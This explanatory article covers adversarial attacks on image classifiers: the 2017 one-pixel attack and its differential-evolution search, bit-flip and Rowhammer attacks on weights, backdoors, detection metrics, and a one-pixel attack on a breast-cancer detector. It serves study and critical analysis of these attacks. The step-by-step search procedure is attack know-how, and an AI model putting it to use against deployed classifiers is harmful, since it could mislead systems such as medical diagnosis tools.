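# Very small adversarial changes to image classifiers, and how easily they are detected

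## What counts as a small change, and what counts as detecting it

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples. An attacker can often make a classifier return the wrong label by changing a picture so slightly that a person would still label it correctly. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. Christian Szegedy and Battista Biggio, with their colleagues, independently found an effective way to make adversarial examples in 2013, according to the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by the US standards agency NIST (2025).

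An attacker can change every pixel slightly, change a single pixel, or leave the image alone and change a single number inside the network. Whether such a change counts as small depends on the measure, which could be how many values were changed or how much each one changed. Detection depends on where someone looks, since inspecting the image won't reveal a change to the network.

### From a picture to class scores

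Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour pictures in ten classes, which researchers use as a standard test. Each picture is a grid of 32 by 32 pixels, or 1,024 in total. Each pixel has a position and a colour, and the colour consists of three numbers between 0 and 255, for red, green and blue. The classifier therefore receives each picture only as a list of 3,072 numbers.

The simplest way to get from numbers to a label is to multiply and add. For each class the classifier holds one weight per input number. Training sets the weights, and they normally stay fixed afterwards. The classifier multiplies every input by its weight, sums the products and adds one more learned constant, the bias. The total is the score of that class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. Farhadi and Pratt (2025), in *Loss Functions*, give a toy example with three classes and an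 image of four grey pixels, whose values are 56, 231, 24 and 2. The cat weights are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0, and the cat bias is 1.1, so

cat score = (0.2 × 56) − (0.5 × 231) + (0.1 × 24) + (2.0 × 2) + 1.1 = −96.8.

With the weights for the other two classes, the same sum comes to 437.9 for dog and 60.75 for ship. The label is dog.

A neural network stacks such sums in layers. In *Neural Networks and Backpropagation*, Fei-Fei, Adeli and colleagues (2025) use an example that fits CIFAR-10, in which 3,072 inputs feed 100 units and those units feed ten class scores. Each unit, or neuron, computes its own weighted sum and passes the result through an activation function, commonly one that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. The output is the unit's activation, which varies from picture to picture while the weights stay the same. Without the activation function,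 the two layers would be equivalent to a single linear classifier. This small network has 308,200 weights and 110 biases. Practical classifiers consist of the same parts, with more layers and more elaborate connections.

Many classifiers end with a step called softmax, which converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) calls these scores logits. Softmax preserves their order, so the label stays the same.

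### Margin and gradient

The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), a study of attacks that change a few pixels, writes it as

m(x′) = f_y(x′) − max_{j≠y} f_j(x′),

where x′ is the altered picture, y the correct class and f_j the score of class j. The attack succeeds exactly when m(x′) falls below zero. If dog is the right answer for the toy image, its margin is 437.9 − 60.75 = 377.15, and an attacker has that much to overcome.

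An attacker can use the gradient to decide whether to raise or lower each input number. For each number, the gradient gives the rate at which the margin changes when that number alone changes by a tiny amount. Backpropagation computes all these rates in one backward pass through the network. But the rates can be badly wrong for large changes, and a change to a single pixel is often large.

The toy image shows this. Its runner-up class is ship, which has a weight of −0.3 on the fourth pixel, while dog has a weight of 0, so the gradient of the margin at that pixel is +0.3. Based on the gradient, brightening the pixel from 2 to 255 should add 75.9 to the margin. But cat has a weight of 2.0 on the same pixel, so its score rises by 506 to 409.2. Cat replaces ship as the runner-up, and the margin drops to 28.7. If the attacker then darkens the second pixel by 16 grey levels, the margin falls to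 −0.1 and the classifier labels the dog as a cat.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* gives a general bound on the error in the gradient's prediction. For one pixel with C colour channels, the error is at most λC/2, where λ measures how fast the gradient changes as the pixel's colour changes. The error would shrink towards zero for a tiny step, but a pixel may change across its whole range, which is why the paper says that "a single admissible pixel change is not small". The bound also assumes a smooth margin, so it does not apply where one runner-up replaces another, as in the toy image, because the margin has a kink there.

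### Footprint and magnitude

An attack's footprint is the number of elements it changes, whether pixels, activations, neurons or bits. Its magnitude is how much it changes them. Changing one pixel in a 32 by 32 picture alters 1 of 1,024 positions, or 0.098%. That pixel has three colour values, each of which can be anything from 0 to 255, so an attacker can choose from 256³ colours at each of 1,024 positions, or about 17 billion pictures.

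Researchers usually measure the distance between two pictures in one of three ways. L0 is the number of places where they differ. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) describes it as measuring the number of altered pixels "but not the amount of perturbation". L∞ is the largest change to any single value, with no limit on how many values change. L2 is the straight-line distance, which depends on both how many values change and by how much. The table applies all three to a 32 by 32 colour picture, with colour values rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

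| Change | Pixels changed (L0) | Largest change to a value (L∞) | Straight-line distance (L2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel goes from black to white | 1 | 1.000 | 1.73 |
| Every value moves by 4/255 | 1,024 | 0.016 | 0.87 |
| Every value moves by 1/255 | 1,024 | 0.004 | 0.22 |

By footprint the single pixel is by far the smallest change. By either of the other measures it is the largest.

Spreading a change thinly over the whole picture does not make it less effective. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) shows a picture that a standard network labels a robin with 98.23% confidence. After a change of at most 4/255 per pixel, too faint for a person to notice, the network mislabels it. Carlini and Wagner fooled a large network, Inception v3, with an even smaller change, altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

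In an attack with a small footprint, the attacker has a pixel budget, k, and may change at most k pixels to any colour. The one-pixel attack is the case k = 1. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim as minimising how many features change rather than how much they change. Figures from different papers are comparable only if the papers count changes the same way. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel as changed if any of its three colour values differs, and *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (2025) likewise treats a colour pixel as one entry made of three values. Counting colour channels separately would give three changes for a single pixel whose three values all differ.

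Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that no distance measure matches human perception perfectly, and *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) makes the same point a decade later. A white dot is easier to notice on a black coat than in a field of daisies, but the two changes can have nearly the same L0 and L2. Guo and colleagues list measures meant to match perception more closely. One, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, is just L2 on another scale for images of a given size, so it also rates the single black-to-white pixel as worse than the faint change to every pixel. Another, the structural similarity index, compares luminance, contrast and structure.

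### What the attacker has to reach

NIST separates what attackers can control from what they know, and lists six attacker capabilities. The four that matter most for very small changes are control of the incoming data, control of the model's parameters, control of the source code, and query access, which means submitting inputs and reading the predictions. The other two concern training data and its labels.

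To change a pixel, an attacker needs to control only the input image and does not need access to the machine that runs the classifier. The change affects only that image and does not alter the network.

An attacker can target three things inside the network, and the changes last for different lengths of time. A change to an activation lasts for one picture. To make it, the attacker has to interfere while the network is computing, either by controlling the software that runs it or by disturbing the chip at the right moment. *The Weight of a Bit* (2026), a study of electromagnetic attacks on small devices, notes that hardware faults can be transient or permanent and can hit activations during computation as well as weights in memory. *TreeFI* (2026), a method for simulating such faults, points out that the effect of a fault in an activation depends on the activation's value, which varies from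 picture to picture, whereas a corrupted weight is the same for every input.

Editing a neuron's weights has a more lasting effect, because it changes how the network treats all later pictures. It requires write access to the model, which a supplier has before delivery and an intruder may gain afterwards. Changing one neuron can also involve changing many numbers. In the example network with 100 units, each unit has 3,072 incoming weights, one bias and ten outgoing weights, for a total of 3,083 numbers.

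The smallest target is one stored bit. A computer often stores a weight as 32 bits, which *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026) divides into one for the sign, eight for the exponent (the scale of the number) and 23 for its digits. The example network would then occupy about 9.9 million bits, so one bit is 0.00001% of the total. Here too, changing a tiny part of the network can change a weight by almost any amount. Flipping the sign bit of 1.5 gives −1.5, and flipping the last digit bit changes it by about one ten-millionth. Flipping the top exponent bit of a weight of 0.5 turns it into roughly 1.7 × 10³⁸.

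An attacker can flip a bit in a model's weights without permission to edit the model. In a technique called Rowhammer, a program repeatedly reads certain rows of a memory chip until bits in neighbouring rows flip. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* points out that this needs no physical access to the machine, though the attacker's program must be able to reach the same memory. *BARE-AI* (2026), which proposes a hardware defence, also lists voltage or clock glitches, electromagnetic pulses and lasers as ways to flip bits. The model then uses the altered weight on every picture until someone restores or reloads it.

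Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the network. A white-box attacker knows its weights and can compute its gradients; NIST uses the term more broadly, to include knowledge of the training data. A black-box attacker sees only outputs, sometimes all the scores and sometimes just the label. A gray-box attacker falls in between and may know the network's design but not its weights. Knowing the weights does not let an attacker change them, since anyone can download a public model without being able to modify the copy that a hospital runs. Keeping the weights secret offers little protection because, as Carlini and Wagner note, an attacker can query the target, train a substitute on its answers, and use attacks that work on the substitute against the target.

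### How to count successes

Guo and colleagues define the attack success rate as the number of successful adversarial examples divided by the total number, expressed as a percentage. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives the label the attacker chose in advance. The definition doesn't specify which pictures belong in the total, and that choice can change the result a lot.

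If a classifier labels eight of ten pictures correctly, and an attack on those eight turns six into errors, the success rate is 6 out of 8, or 75%. Dividing by all ten pictures would give 60%. Also counting the two original mistakes as successes would give 80%, although the attacker did nothing to them. Carlini and Wagner similarly observe that if a classifier is right only 80% of the time, then in 20% of cases the easiest attack requires no change. If the attacker wanted "truck" each time and got it for two of the eight pictures, the targeted success rate is 25%.

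Robust accuracy removes some of this ambiguity. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* defines it as the percentage of all evaluation pictures that the classifier labels correctly and the attack fails to break. In the example, two of the ten pictures survive, so robust accuracy is 20%. A lower figure means a stronger attack. Robust accuracy equals ordinary accuracy multiplied by the share of correctly labelled pictures that survive, or 0.8 × 0.25 in the example.

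Robust accuracy and success rate are not interchangeable. Suppose a second classifier labels only four of the ten pictures correctly, and the attack makes it mislabel two of those. Its robust accuracy is again 20%, but the attack's success rate is 50% instead of 75%. The second classifier looks more robust by success rate only because it labeled fewer pictures correctly before the attack.

### Where a defender can look

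A defender can inspect the image by eye, test it statistically, or examine the network's activations, weights, and outputs on test data.

A person inspecting a picture normally has only the altered version, so they must judge whether it looks odd, which is harder than comparing it with the original side by side. In many systems nobody looks at the pictures, but a program can check every one, for example by searching for pixels that fit poorly with their neighbours.

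The defender can monitor activations by recording how each unit behaves on clean pictures and then flagging departures from that pattern. This requires access to the running network. It may expose an altered picture as well as an altered activation, because a changed pixel can affect the scores only by changing activations along the way.

A defender who has a trusted copy of the weights can detect any change, however small, by comparing the two sets bit by bit. Without a trusted copy, the defender must judge whether hundreds of thousands of numbers look normal. The comparison must include the weights loaded in working memory, since a bit flip there leaves the file on disk intact. Memory hardware often carries error-correcting codes, which add check bits so that the machine can repair or report some flips. *BARE-AI* warns that several flips close together can evade the simpler codes.

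The last option is to run labelled test pictures through the network and check whether it still classifies them correctly. This catches damage that causes many errors. It can easily miss a backdoor, a hidden change to the model that causes a chosen error on certain inputs but leaves ordinary behaviour intact. A single neuron can be enough to build a backdoor. Its trigger is the input, or the pattern added to an input, that sets it off, and test pictures without the trigger won't expose it. The test also can't reveal that someone altered the pixels of an incoming picture, because that doesn't change the network.

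Evaluating a detector requires two figures. The detection rate is the share of attacked items that it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of clean items that it flags. *USAD* (2026), a statistical detector for altered pictures, calls these "detection power" and "type-I error". The detection rate is not enough by itself, since a detector that flags everything scores 100%. When attacks are rare, most warnings can be false even if both rates look good. Suppose 10 pictures in 10,000 are attacks, and a detector has a 90% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate. It will catch nine attacks and raise about 500 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its warnings will be correct.

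Both figures hold only for the attacks in the test. In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses knowledge of the detector or defence to design the attack. If a detector checks for pixels that stand out from their neighbours, the attacker can use only colours that blend in, though fewer pictures will then be misclassified. NIST describes a history of defences that did well against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones, and it calls for testing against strong adaptive attacks. One well-known case is defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the class probabilities that a first network produces. It had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner studied why those attacks failed, built three new ones, and reached a 100% success rate on the defended networks.

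## Changing one pixel: the 2017 attack and its success rates

The best-known one-pixel attack dates from 2017, but researchers had seen the effect a year earlier. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016), in *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, called a pixel critical if changing it alone makes a network misclassify the image. They found critical pixels by picking a pixel at random, overwriting it with an extreme value and checking whether the label changed.

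A common preparatory step had already rescaled the pictures' colour values so that some were negative and some positive. In the chosen pixel, the program replaced each positive value with a fixed number p and each negative value with −p. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan tried p = 1, 5, 10 and 100 on 1,000 test pictures from each of four datasets. For each picture, they tested half as many random pixels as it contained. They left out pictures that the network misclassified before any change.

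At p = 100, almost 80% of the pixels tested in CIFAR-10 pictures were critical. But a value that large can fall outside the range of real pictures, in which case an ordinary image file could not store the altered picture. The 80% figure therefore shows how much influence one input position has when its value is unlimited. Smaller changes sometimes worked too. At p = 1, changing a single pixel in each picture led the classifier to label an automobile as a truck and a cat as a dog.

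Critical pixels were rarer in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and in STL10, whose pictures measure 96 by 96 pixels. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan suggest this is because most pixels in a digit picture are empty background, and each pixel matters less in a larger picture. For ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, they instead changed random sets of 50 pixels, about 0.1% of each picture.

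To stay within valid colours, they built another attack that chooses its pixels more carefully. It tries changes at a random tenth of the positions, keeps the few that most reduce the probability of the correct class, and searches their neighbours in the next round. On ImageNet it altered an average of about 200 pixels per picture, well under 1% of the total. This did not show how often changing a single pixel to a valid colour is enough to fool a classifier.

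### How the attack finds its pixel

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, fixed the budget at one pixel and searched for the best position and colour. For a targeted attack, the problem is to

maximise f_adv(x + e) subject to ‖e‖₀ ≤ 1,

where x is the picture, e is the change, f_adv is the probability that the network gives to the attacker's chosen class, and ‖e‖₀ is the L0 count in pixels.

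A candidate solution consists of five numbers: the pixel's column and row, and its new red, green and blue values. An attack on three pixels needs 15 numbers (*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, 2019).

The attacker cannot try all of the about 17 billion possible one-pixel changes to a CIFAR-10 picture and, with only black-box access, has no gradients to follow. Su and colleagues therefore used differential evolution, a search method that needs only a score for each candidate. Rainer Storn and Kenneth Price published the method in 1997.

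1. The program draws 400 random candidates. It picks positions uniformly over the picture and colour values from a bell curve with mean 128 and standard deviation 127.
2. For each of the 400, the parents, it makes one child by combining three randomly chosen candidates.
3. It puts each child's pixel into the original picture, runs the classifier and reads the probability of the target class.
4. If a child scores higher than its parent, it takes the parent's place. Otherwise the parent stays.
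5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 for up to 100 generations, and stops early once the target class passes 50%.

The standard formula for a child is

child = r₁ + F × (r₂ − r₃),

where r₁, r₂ and r₃ are three different candidates and F is a scale factor, here 0.5. Suppose the program draws

r₁ = (10, 12, 200, 40, 90)
r₂ = (20, 8, 250, 100, 30)
r₃ = (14, 16, 130, 60, 110).

The difference r₂ − r₃ is (6, −8, 120, 40, −80), and half of it is (3, −4, 60, 20, −40). Adding that to r₁ gives (13, 8, 260, 60, 50). Red cannot exceed 255, so a program has to bring it back into range, for example by capping it. The child then changes the pixel in column 13, row 8 to a strong red. If the target class has a probability of 12% with the parent's change and 19% with the child's, the child replaces the parent.

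Su and colleagues print the formula with a plus sign between r₂ and r₃, which is almost certainly a mistake. Columns run from 1 to 32 and average 16.5 in the first generation, so with a plus sign the average child would land in column 33, just outside the picture. With a minus sign, the difference averages zero and shrinks as the candidates become more alike, so the search takes large steps early and small ones later.

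Differential evolution usually includes crossover, which copies some of the parent's numbers into the child. Su and colleagues left it out, so all five of the child's numbers come from the formula. Each child competes only with its own parent, so a mediocre candidate in an unexplored part of the picture can survive for a while. This makes the search less likely to settle too early on one spot.

The attacker needs the class probabilities, so Su and colleagues call the method "semi-black-box". *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* questions even that term, because only some black-box systems return probabilities. If a service returned only the winning label, nearly all candidates would look equally bad, and the search would have little information to guide it.

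### Two CIFAR-10 test sets with very different results

Su and colleagues attacked three convolutional networks, which slide small grids of weights across the picture instead of connecting every pixel to every unit. They tested the networks on the original CIFAR-10 test set and on pictures from Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. Kaggle offers 300,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, some of them rotated, clipped, blurred or containing bad pixels.

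| Success rate with one pixel | AllConv | Network in Network | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle pictures, any other label | 68.71% | 72.85% | 63.53% |
| Kaggle pictures, chosen label | 19.82% | 23.15% | 17.09% |
| Original pictures, any other label | 22.60% | 35.20% | 31.40% |
| Original pictures, chosen label | 3.56% | 4.93% | 6.00% |

For its Kaggle results, "One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks" used 500 random pictures per network and ran nine targeted attacks on each picture, one for every other class. An untargeted attack counted as successful if any of the nine worked. When an attack succeeded, the networks gave the new label an average probability of between 65% and 79%.

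Some of these numbers differ between versions of the paper. In one version, Su and colleagues give 71.66% for Network in Network instead of 72.85%. They also report that the average image could be misclassified as 1.8, 2.1 and 1.5 other classes on the three networks, while another version gives 1.9, 2.3 and 1.7. The lower set agrees with the table, since multiplying the targeted rates by nine gives the same numbers.

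The gap between the two test sets matters much more. On AllConv, the untargeted rate drops from 68.71% on the Kaggle set to 22.60% on the original set. Su and colleagues explain this partly by the noise in the Kaggle pictures, which makes the networks less accurate and less confident, leaving the attacker a smaller margin to overcome. They also attacked only correctly classified pictures on the original set, but all pictures on the Kaggle set, where they took the network's own answer as the true label. A success there could mean moving a picture from one wrong label to another, or even to the right one.

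Pictures that AllConv misclassified before the attack cannot account for most of the gap. AllConv classified 86.94% of the unaltered pictures correctly. If that figure holds for the 500 pictures attacked, it had already misclassified about 13% of them. Even if the attack succeeded on all of those, its success rate on the rest would still be about 64%. The different way of counting therefore explains at most five of the 46 percentage points, so the noise is the most likely main cause.

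Su and colleagues also slightly altered two of the networks, and for the targeted attacks on the original pictures they cut the search to 300 candidates and 50 generations. That allows about 15,000 trial pictures, fewer than the averages of 16,000 and 20,000 that successful attacks on AllConv and VGG16 had needed with the Kaggle pictures. The shorter search may partly explain the low targeted rates. It probably did not affect the untargeted rates, since a separate untargeted attack gave almost the same results as counting successes among the targeted ones.

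The better estimate is that changing one pixel causes a misclassification for about 23% to 35% of ordinary, correctly classified CIFAR-10 pictures, depending on the network. The ranking of the networks also varies with the picture set, as VGG16 resisted the attack best on the Kaggle pictures but did worse than AllConv on the original ones.

The attacker also has little choice of label. A cat is far easier to turn into a dog than into an automobile, and changes between two classes are usually about equally common in both directions. One exception is that ships often became airplanes on the original test set, but the reverse was rare. Some pictures can be moved to any other class. With a different pixel change for each target, AllConv assigned one picture of a dog to all nine other classes, each time with a probability near 100%.

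### Larger pictures and more pixels

Su and colleagues also attacked AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, using pictures of 227 by 227 pixels. Each has about 50 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 picture, but the search still used 400 candidates and 100 generations. This attack was untargeted, so the search was designed to lower the probability of the correct class. It stopped once that probability fell below 5%, and the program then checked whether another class had the highest probability.

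The one-pixel attack on AlexNet succeeded on 16.04% of 150 pictures, or about 24. With so few pictures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 22%. AlexNet gave the wrong label an average probability of only 22.91%. A low figure is to be expected because the search did not promote any particular wrong class.

In an earlier version of the paper, from February 2018, Su and colleagues reported a success rate of 41.22% on 600 pictures, with an average probability of about 5.5% for the winning label. The later version gives 16.04% and describes how they converted the pictures from JPEG files before the attack, though one passage still discusses the old 5.53% probability.

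The attack gets stronger with more pixels. On the Kaggle pictures, changing three pixels instead of one raised the untargeted success rate on AllConv from 68.71% to 86.53%, and the targeted rate from 19.82% to 40.57%. Five pixels gave 86.34% and 44.00%. It is unclear whether the benefit levels off after three pixels, because the paper names two different networks for the five-pixel attack, AllConv in the main text and Network in Network in the caption of the results table. If the caption is right, the three-pixel and five-pixel results come from different networks and should not be read as one trend. If the text is right, the small drop in the untargeted rate must come from the search or from chance, because five pixels can do anything three can.

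Su and colleagues compare their one-pixel attack, which had a 35.20% success rate on Network in Network, with the local search by Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan, which reached 97.89% by changing 33 pixels on average. An attack that slightly changes all 1,024 pixels reached 93.67%. The one-pixel attack is weak compared with these two, and newer methods that change at most a few dozen pixels are even stronger.

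### What the attack costs, and how much luck can do

Testing each candidate takes one run of the classifier, which Su and colleagues call an evaluation. The table gives the average number of evaluations per successfully attacked picture and the average change to each of the pixel's three colour values. For the three CIFAR-10 networks, it also compares the search with random guessing on the Kaggle pictures.

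| | AllConv | Network in Network | VGG16 | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 16,000 | 12,400 | 20,000 | 25,600 |
| Colour change per channel (of 255) | 123 | 133 | 145 | 158 |
| Success with differential evolution | 68.71% | 72.85% | 63.53% | 16.04% |
| Success with random changes | 49.70% | 41.72% | 15.57% | not tested |

With 400 candidates per generation, 16,000 evaluations correspond to 40 generations. The search is efficient because it tests about one millionth of the 17 billion possible changes. But 16,000 queries are a lot of traffic if the classifier runs on someone else's server. An operator who kept a log would see thousands of copies of one picture, each differing from the original in a single pixel.

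The colour changes are large. A channel at 128, the middle of its range, can move by at most 128, so an average change of 123 to 158 means the attack often pushes a channel close to one of its extremes. Su and colleagues hoped that changing few pixels would hide an attack, but they did not test whether people notice the changed pixel.

Random guessing does surprisingly well on two of the three networks, with success rates of 49.70% on AllConv and 41.72% on Network in Network. Su and colleagues conclude that vulnerable pixels are quite common there. On VGG16 its rate was only 15.57%, against 63.53% for differential evolution, so most of the attack's success on that network comes from searching rather than guessing.

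Any estimate of how common the vulnerable pixels are depends on how many random guesses the program made, and the paper gives inconsistent figures. One passage gives 100 random changes per picture, while the next gives 80,000 evaluations for both methods, which is itself twice what one search of 400 candidates and 100 generations would use. If 100 guesses broke half the pictures, then roughly one random change in a hundred must work in many of them, but if it took 80,000, the rate could be as low as one in tens of thousands. The comparison shows that differential evolution beats random guessing, but not how many random guesses an attacker would need.

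### Why one pixel can be enough

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues had attributed adversarial examples to thousands of small effects, which add up to a large change in the scores when every input value shifts slightly in the harmful direction. Su and colleagues suggest that this explanation might not be necessary, since their attack changes only one pixel.

Shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 4 grey levels makes a total change of 12,288 levels. Changing the three values of one pixel by 140 each makes a total change of 420, about 29 times less. In a purely linear classifier with weights of similar size, the one-pixel change would move the scores only about 3% as far. A successful one-pixel attack therefore needs a picture that the network classifies by a small margin, or a spot where the network is unusually sensitive.

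Kügler, Distergoft and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Adversarial Examples*, found signs of both. They used black-and-white pictures simple enough that they could test every pixel. Each picture showed one line through the centre, and the task was to decide whether the line's angle was between 0 and 40 degrees. They trained 75 small networks on every picture their generator could produce, until each network classified all the pictures correctly, and then flipped each pixel of each picture in turn.

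All 75 networks made mistakes after some of the flips, but only when the line lay close to 0 or 40 degrees, where the correct answer changes. The share of flips that caused mistakes fell as the pictures grew larger. Most of the harmful pixels lay some distance from the line, so the networks were sensitive to pixels that had no bearing on the answer. The networks had three layers and classified toy pictures, and Kügler and colleagues planned to test whether the pattern holds more widely.

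To see what happens inside a larger network, Vargas and Su (2019), in *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, compared its activations before and after the change. In a convolutional network, each small grid of weights, or kernel, produces a grid of activations called a feature map. For layer i, their propagation map is

PM_i = max_k |FM_{i,k} − FM_{i,k}^adv|,

where FM_{i,k} is the feature map of kernel k for the original picture and FM_{i,k}^adv is the same map for the altered one. At each position it records the largest change in any of the layer's feature maps. The 2019 text omits the absolute-value bars, which would hide every activation that rises, but the 2020 version includes them.

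The effect of changing one pixel spreads from layer to layer because the kernel's positions overlap. A 3 by 3 kernel that moves one pixel at a time covers any given pixel in nine positions, so changing that pixel can affect a 3 by 3 block in the first layer's output. The block grows to 5 by 5 in the second layer and 7 by 7 in the third. After 16 such layers it measures 33 by 33, enough to cover a whole CIFAR-10 image if the changed pixel is at the centre. Layers that shrink the feature maps make the effect spread faster.

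Vargas and Su observed this spreading in ResNet, a much deeper network. In one successful attack, the change began as a small spot and grew to strongly affect more than a quarter of the last layer's map. At some positions, the difference was nearly as large as the layer's largest activation.

But spreading alone does not change the label. In one failed attack, on a picture of a horse, the effect spread at least as strongly as in the successful example and lowered the network's confidence from 99% to 52%, but the label stayed the same. In another, on an airplane, the effect also spread widely, but confidence fell only from 100% to 99%. In a third, on a cat, the effect had almost vanished by the last layer. When Vargas and Su averaged the maps of 318 successful and 682 failed attacks, the two groups looked much alike, except that the successful pixels tended to be nearer the centre of the picture.

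A defender who measured only the average size of the disturbance in each layer therefore could not tell a successful attack from a harmless stray pixel. Computing the propagation map also requires the original picture, which a defender normally doesn't have.

Vargas and Su then tested how much the exact position matters. They attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and counted successes only on those the network had classified correctly. The success rate was 33% for ResNet and 59% for LeNet, an older and smaller network. For each success, they applied the same colour change at a random position in the original picture, and separately at one of the eight pixels next to the one the attack had changed.

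The change fooled ResNet 3.1% of the time and LeNet 4.9% when made at a random position, but 31.3% and 33.1% of the time when made next to the successful pixel. Vargas and Su conclude that the weakness lies in certain receptive fields rather than in single pixels. A unit's receptive field is the area of the picture that can influence it, and neighbouring pixels fall within most of the same receptive fields. With a 3 by 3 kernel, each pixel contributes to nine sums. The pixel beside it contributes to six of those, and a diagonal neighbour to four.

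The test is better evidence for a vulnerable area than for a single vulnerable pixel, since in ResNet moving the change to a neighbouring pixel still works about ten times as often as moving it to a random place. But Vargas and Su overstate this when they write that the convolution gives the same result for nearby positions, because neighbouring pixels enter each sum with different weights, and about two thirds of the shifted changes failed. They also argue from the similar rates in two very different networks, but two networks are weak evidence for a general rule.

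### What later studies have tested

For their 2026 review, Morshed and colleagues searched the literature from October 2017 to February 2026 and selected 32 studies of one-pixel attacks and defences. Differential evolution is still the most common search method in these studies. Its main drawback is the number of queries it needs, which most of the newer methods try to reduce.

Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen (2023), in *One Pixel Adversarial Attacks via Sketched Programs*, use a computer to write the search procedure. They supply a sketch, a program with gaps, and their tool OPPSLA fills the gaps so that the finished program needs few queries. According to their conference abstract, OPPSLA often needs an order of magnitude fewer queries than earlier attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. Morshed and colleagues report that it needs a third as many queries as differential evolution. A finished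 program also works on other classifiers, whereas differential evolution starts from scratch on every picture. Morshed and colleagues warn that the programs may fit the conditions in the sketch too closely.

RISOPA combines an evolutionary search with gradient information and runs up to 57 times faster than plain differential evolution, but it needs partial access to the model. CriPI selects critical pixels step by step. It takes about a minute per picture and reaches an 83% success rate on CIFAR-10 with five pixels, but it suits only low-resolution pictures.

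As Morshed and colleagues note, these success rates do not form a ranking. The studies used different networks, pictures, pixel budgets and definitions of success. Morshed and colleagues' own summary of the original attack gives success rates of up to 68% on CIFAR-10 without making clear that 68% is the average for the altered Kaggle pictures. The rate for ordinary, correctly classified pictures is half that or less.

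Most of the 32 studies use small, simple datasets such as CIFAR-10 and MNIST, though a few use medical images, traffic signs or faces. Morshed and colleagues rate only four as highly diverse. They count 28 studies as reproducible, but only two come with complete code.

The attack is easier on small pictures, because each pixel makes up more of the input. Nearly all the studies also let the attacker give the classifier exact pixel values. A camera adds noise and blur, and compression or resizing can alter the pixel further before it reaches the network. In one experiment with physical changes to traffic signs, the attack worked 25% of the time at viewing angles of up to 45 degrees. Morshed and colleagues conclude that the one-pixel attack is mainly useful for probing how fragile a network is, and poses a limited threat to systems that take their own photographs.

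The largest gap in the evidence concerns vision transformers, which now compete with convolutional networks. Almost all the evidence comes from convolutional networks such as VGG, ResNet and LeNet. A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and lets every patch influence every other. A single pixel is only 1 of 256 in a 16-by-16 patch, so its effect might get diluted. But each of those numbers is a weighted sum in which every pixel has its own weight, and the attacker can search for the patch and position where the weights matter most. None of the 32 studies measured whether the patches protect against one-pixel attacks, and Morshed and colleagues caution against concluding from this that transformers are either safer or more vulnerable.

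## One pixel in cancer-tissue images, and whether people can see it

Researchers at JAMK University of Applied Sciences in Finland have tried the one-pixel attack on a classifier for detecting signs of breast cancer. Their studies also raise the question of whether a person looking at the picture would notice the changed pixel, which the 2017 experiments left open.

### Attacking a detector of dividing cells

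*One-Pixel Attack Deceives Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Cancer* (Korpihalkola, Sipola and colleagues, 2020) used tissue images from TUPAC16, a 2016 competition on measuring how fast tumours grow. The dataset has 500 microscope scans of whole tissue slides. An IBM script cuts the scans into 64-by-64-pixel images and labels each one "mitosis" if it shows a dividing cell or "normal" if it doesn't.

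They attacked IBM's MAX breast cancer detector, a modified ResNet-50 that returns a probability of mitosis between 0 and 1. They had black-box access and used only mitosis images that scored at least 0.9 before the attack and normal-tissue images that scored at most 0.1. They searched for the pixel with differential evolution, as in the 2017 attack, but with 200 candidates instead of 400.

If the attack changes the classifier's label from mitosis to normal, a doctor who relies on it may miss a cancer, while the reverse change may lead to needless tests or treatment for a healthy patient. Korpihalkola and colleagues attacked 5,343 mitosis pictures and 80,725 normal ones in five days of computing. They counted an attack as successful if the classifier's score crossed 0.5.

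The reported success rates are 91% for mitosis pictures and 84% for normal ones, but both leave out most of the failures. The program stopped its search on a picture when the first round of candidates all scored about the same, and the rates exclude those pictures. This happened with 1,594 mitosis pictures (30%) and 80,520 normal ones (99.7%). The 91% is therefore 3,407 out of 3,749 pictures, and the 84% is 173 out of 205.

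The 3,407 successes amount to 64% of all the mitosis pictures. *Chromatic and spatial analysis of one-pixel attacks against an image classifier* (Alatalo, Korpihalkola and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up study of the same attacks, reports that 3,871 pushed the score below 0.9, so at most 72% can have pushed it below 0.5. For normal pictures, only 319 attacks, or 0.4% of the total, raised the score above even 0.1.

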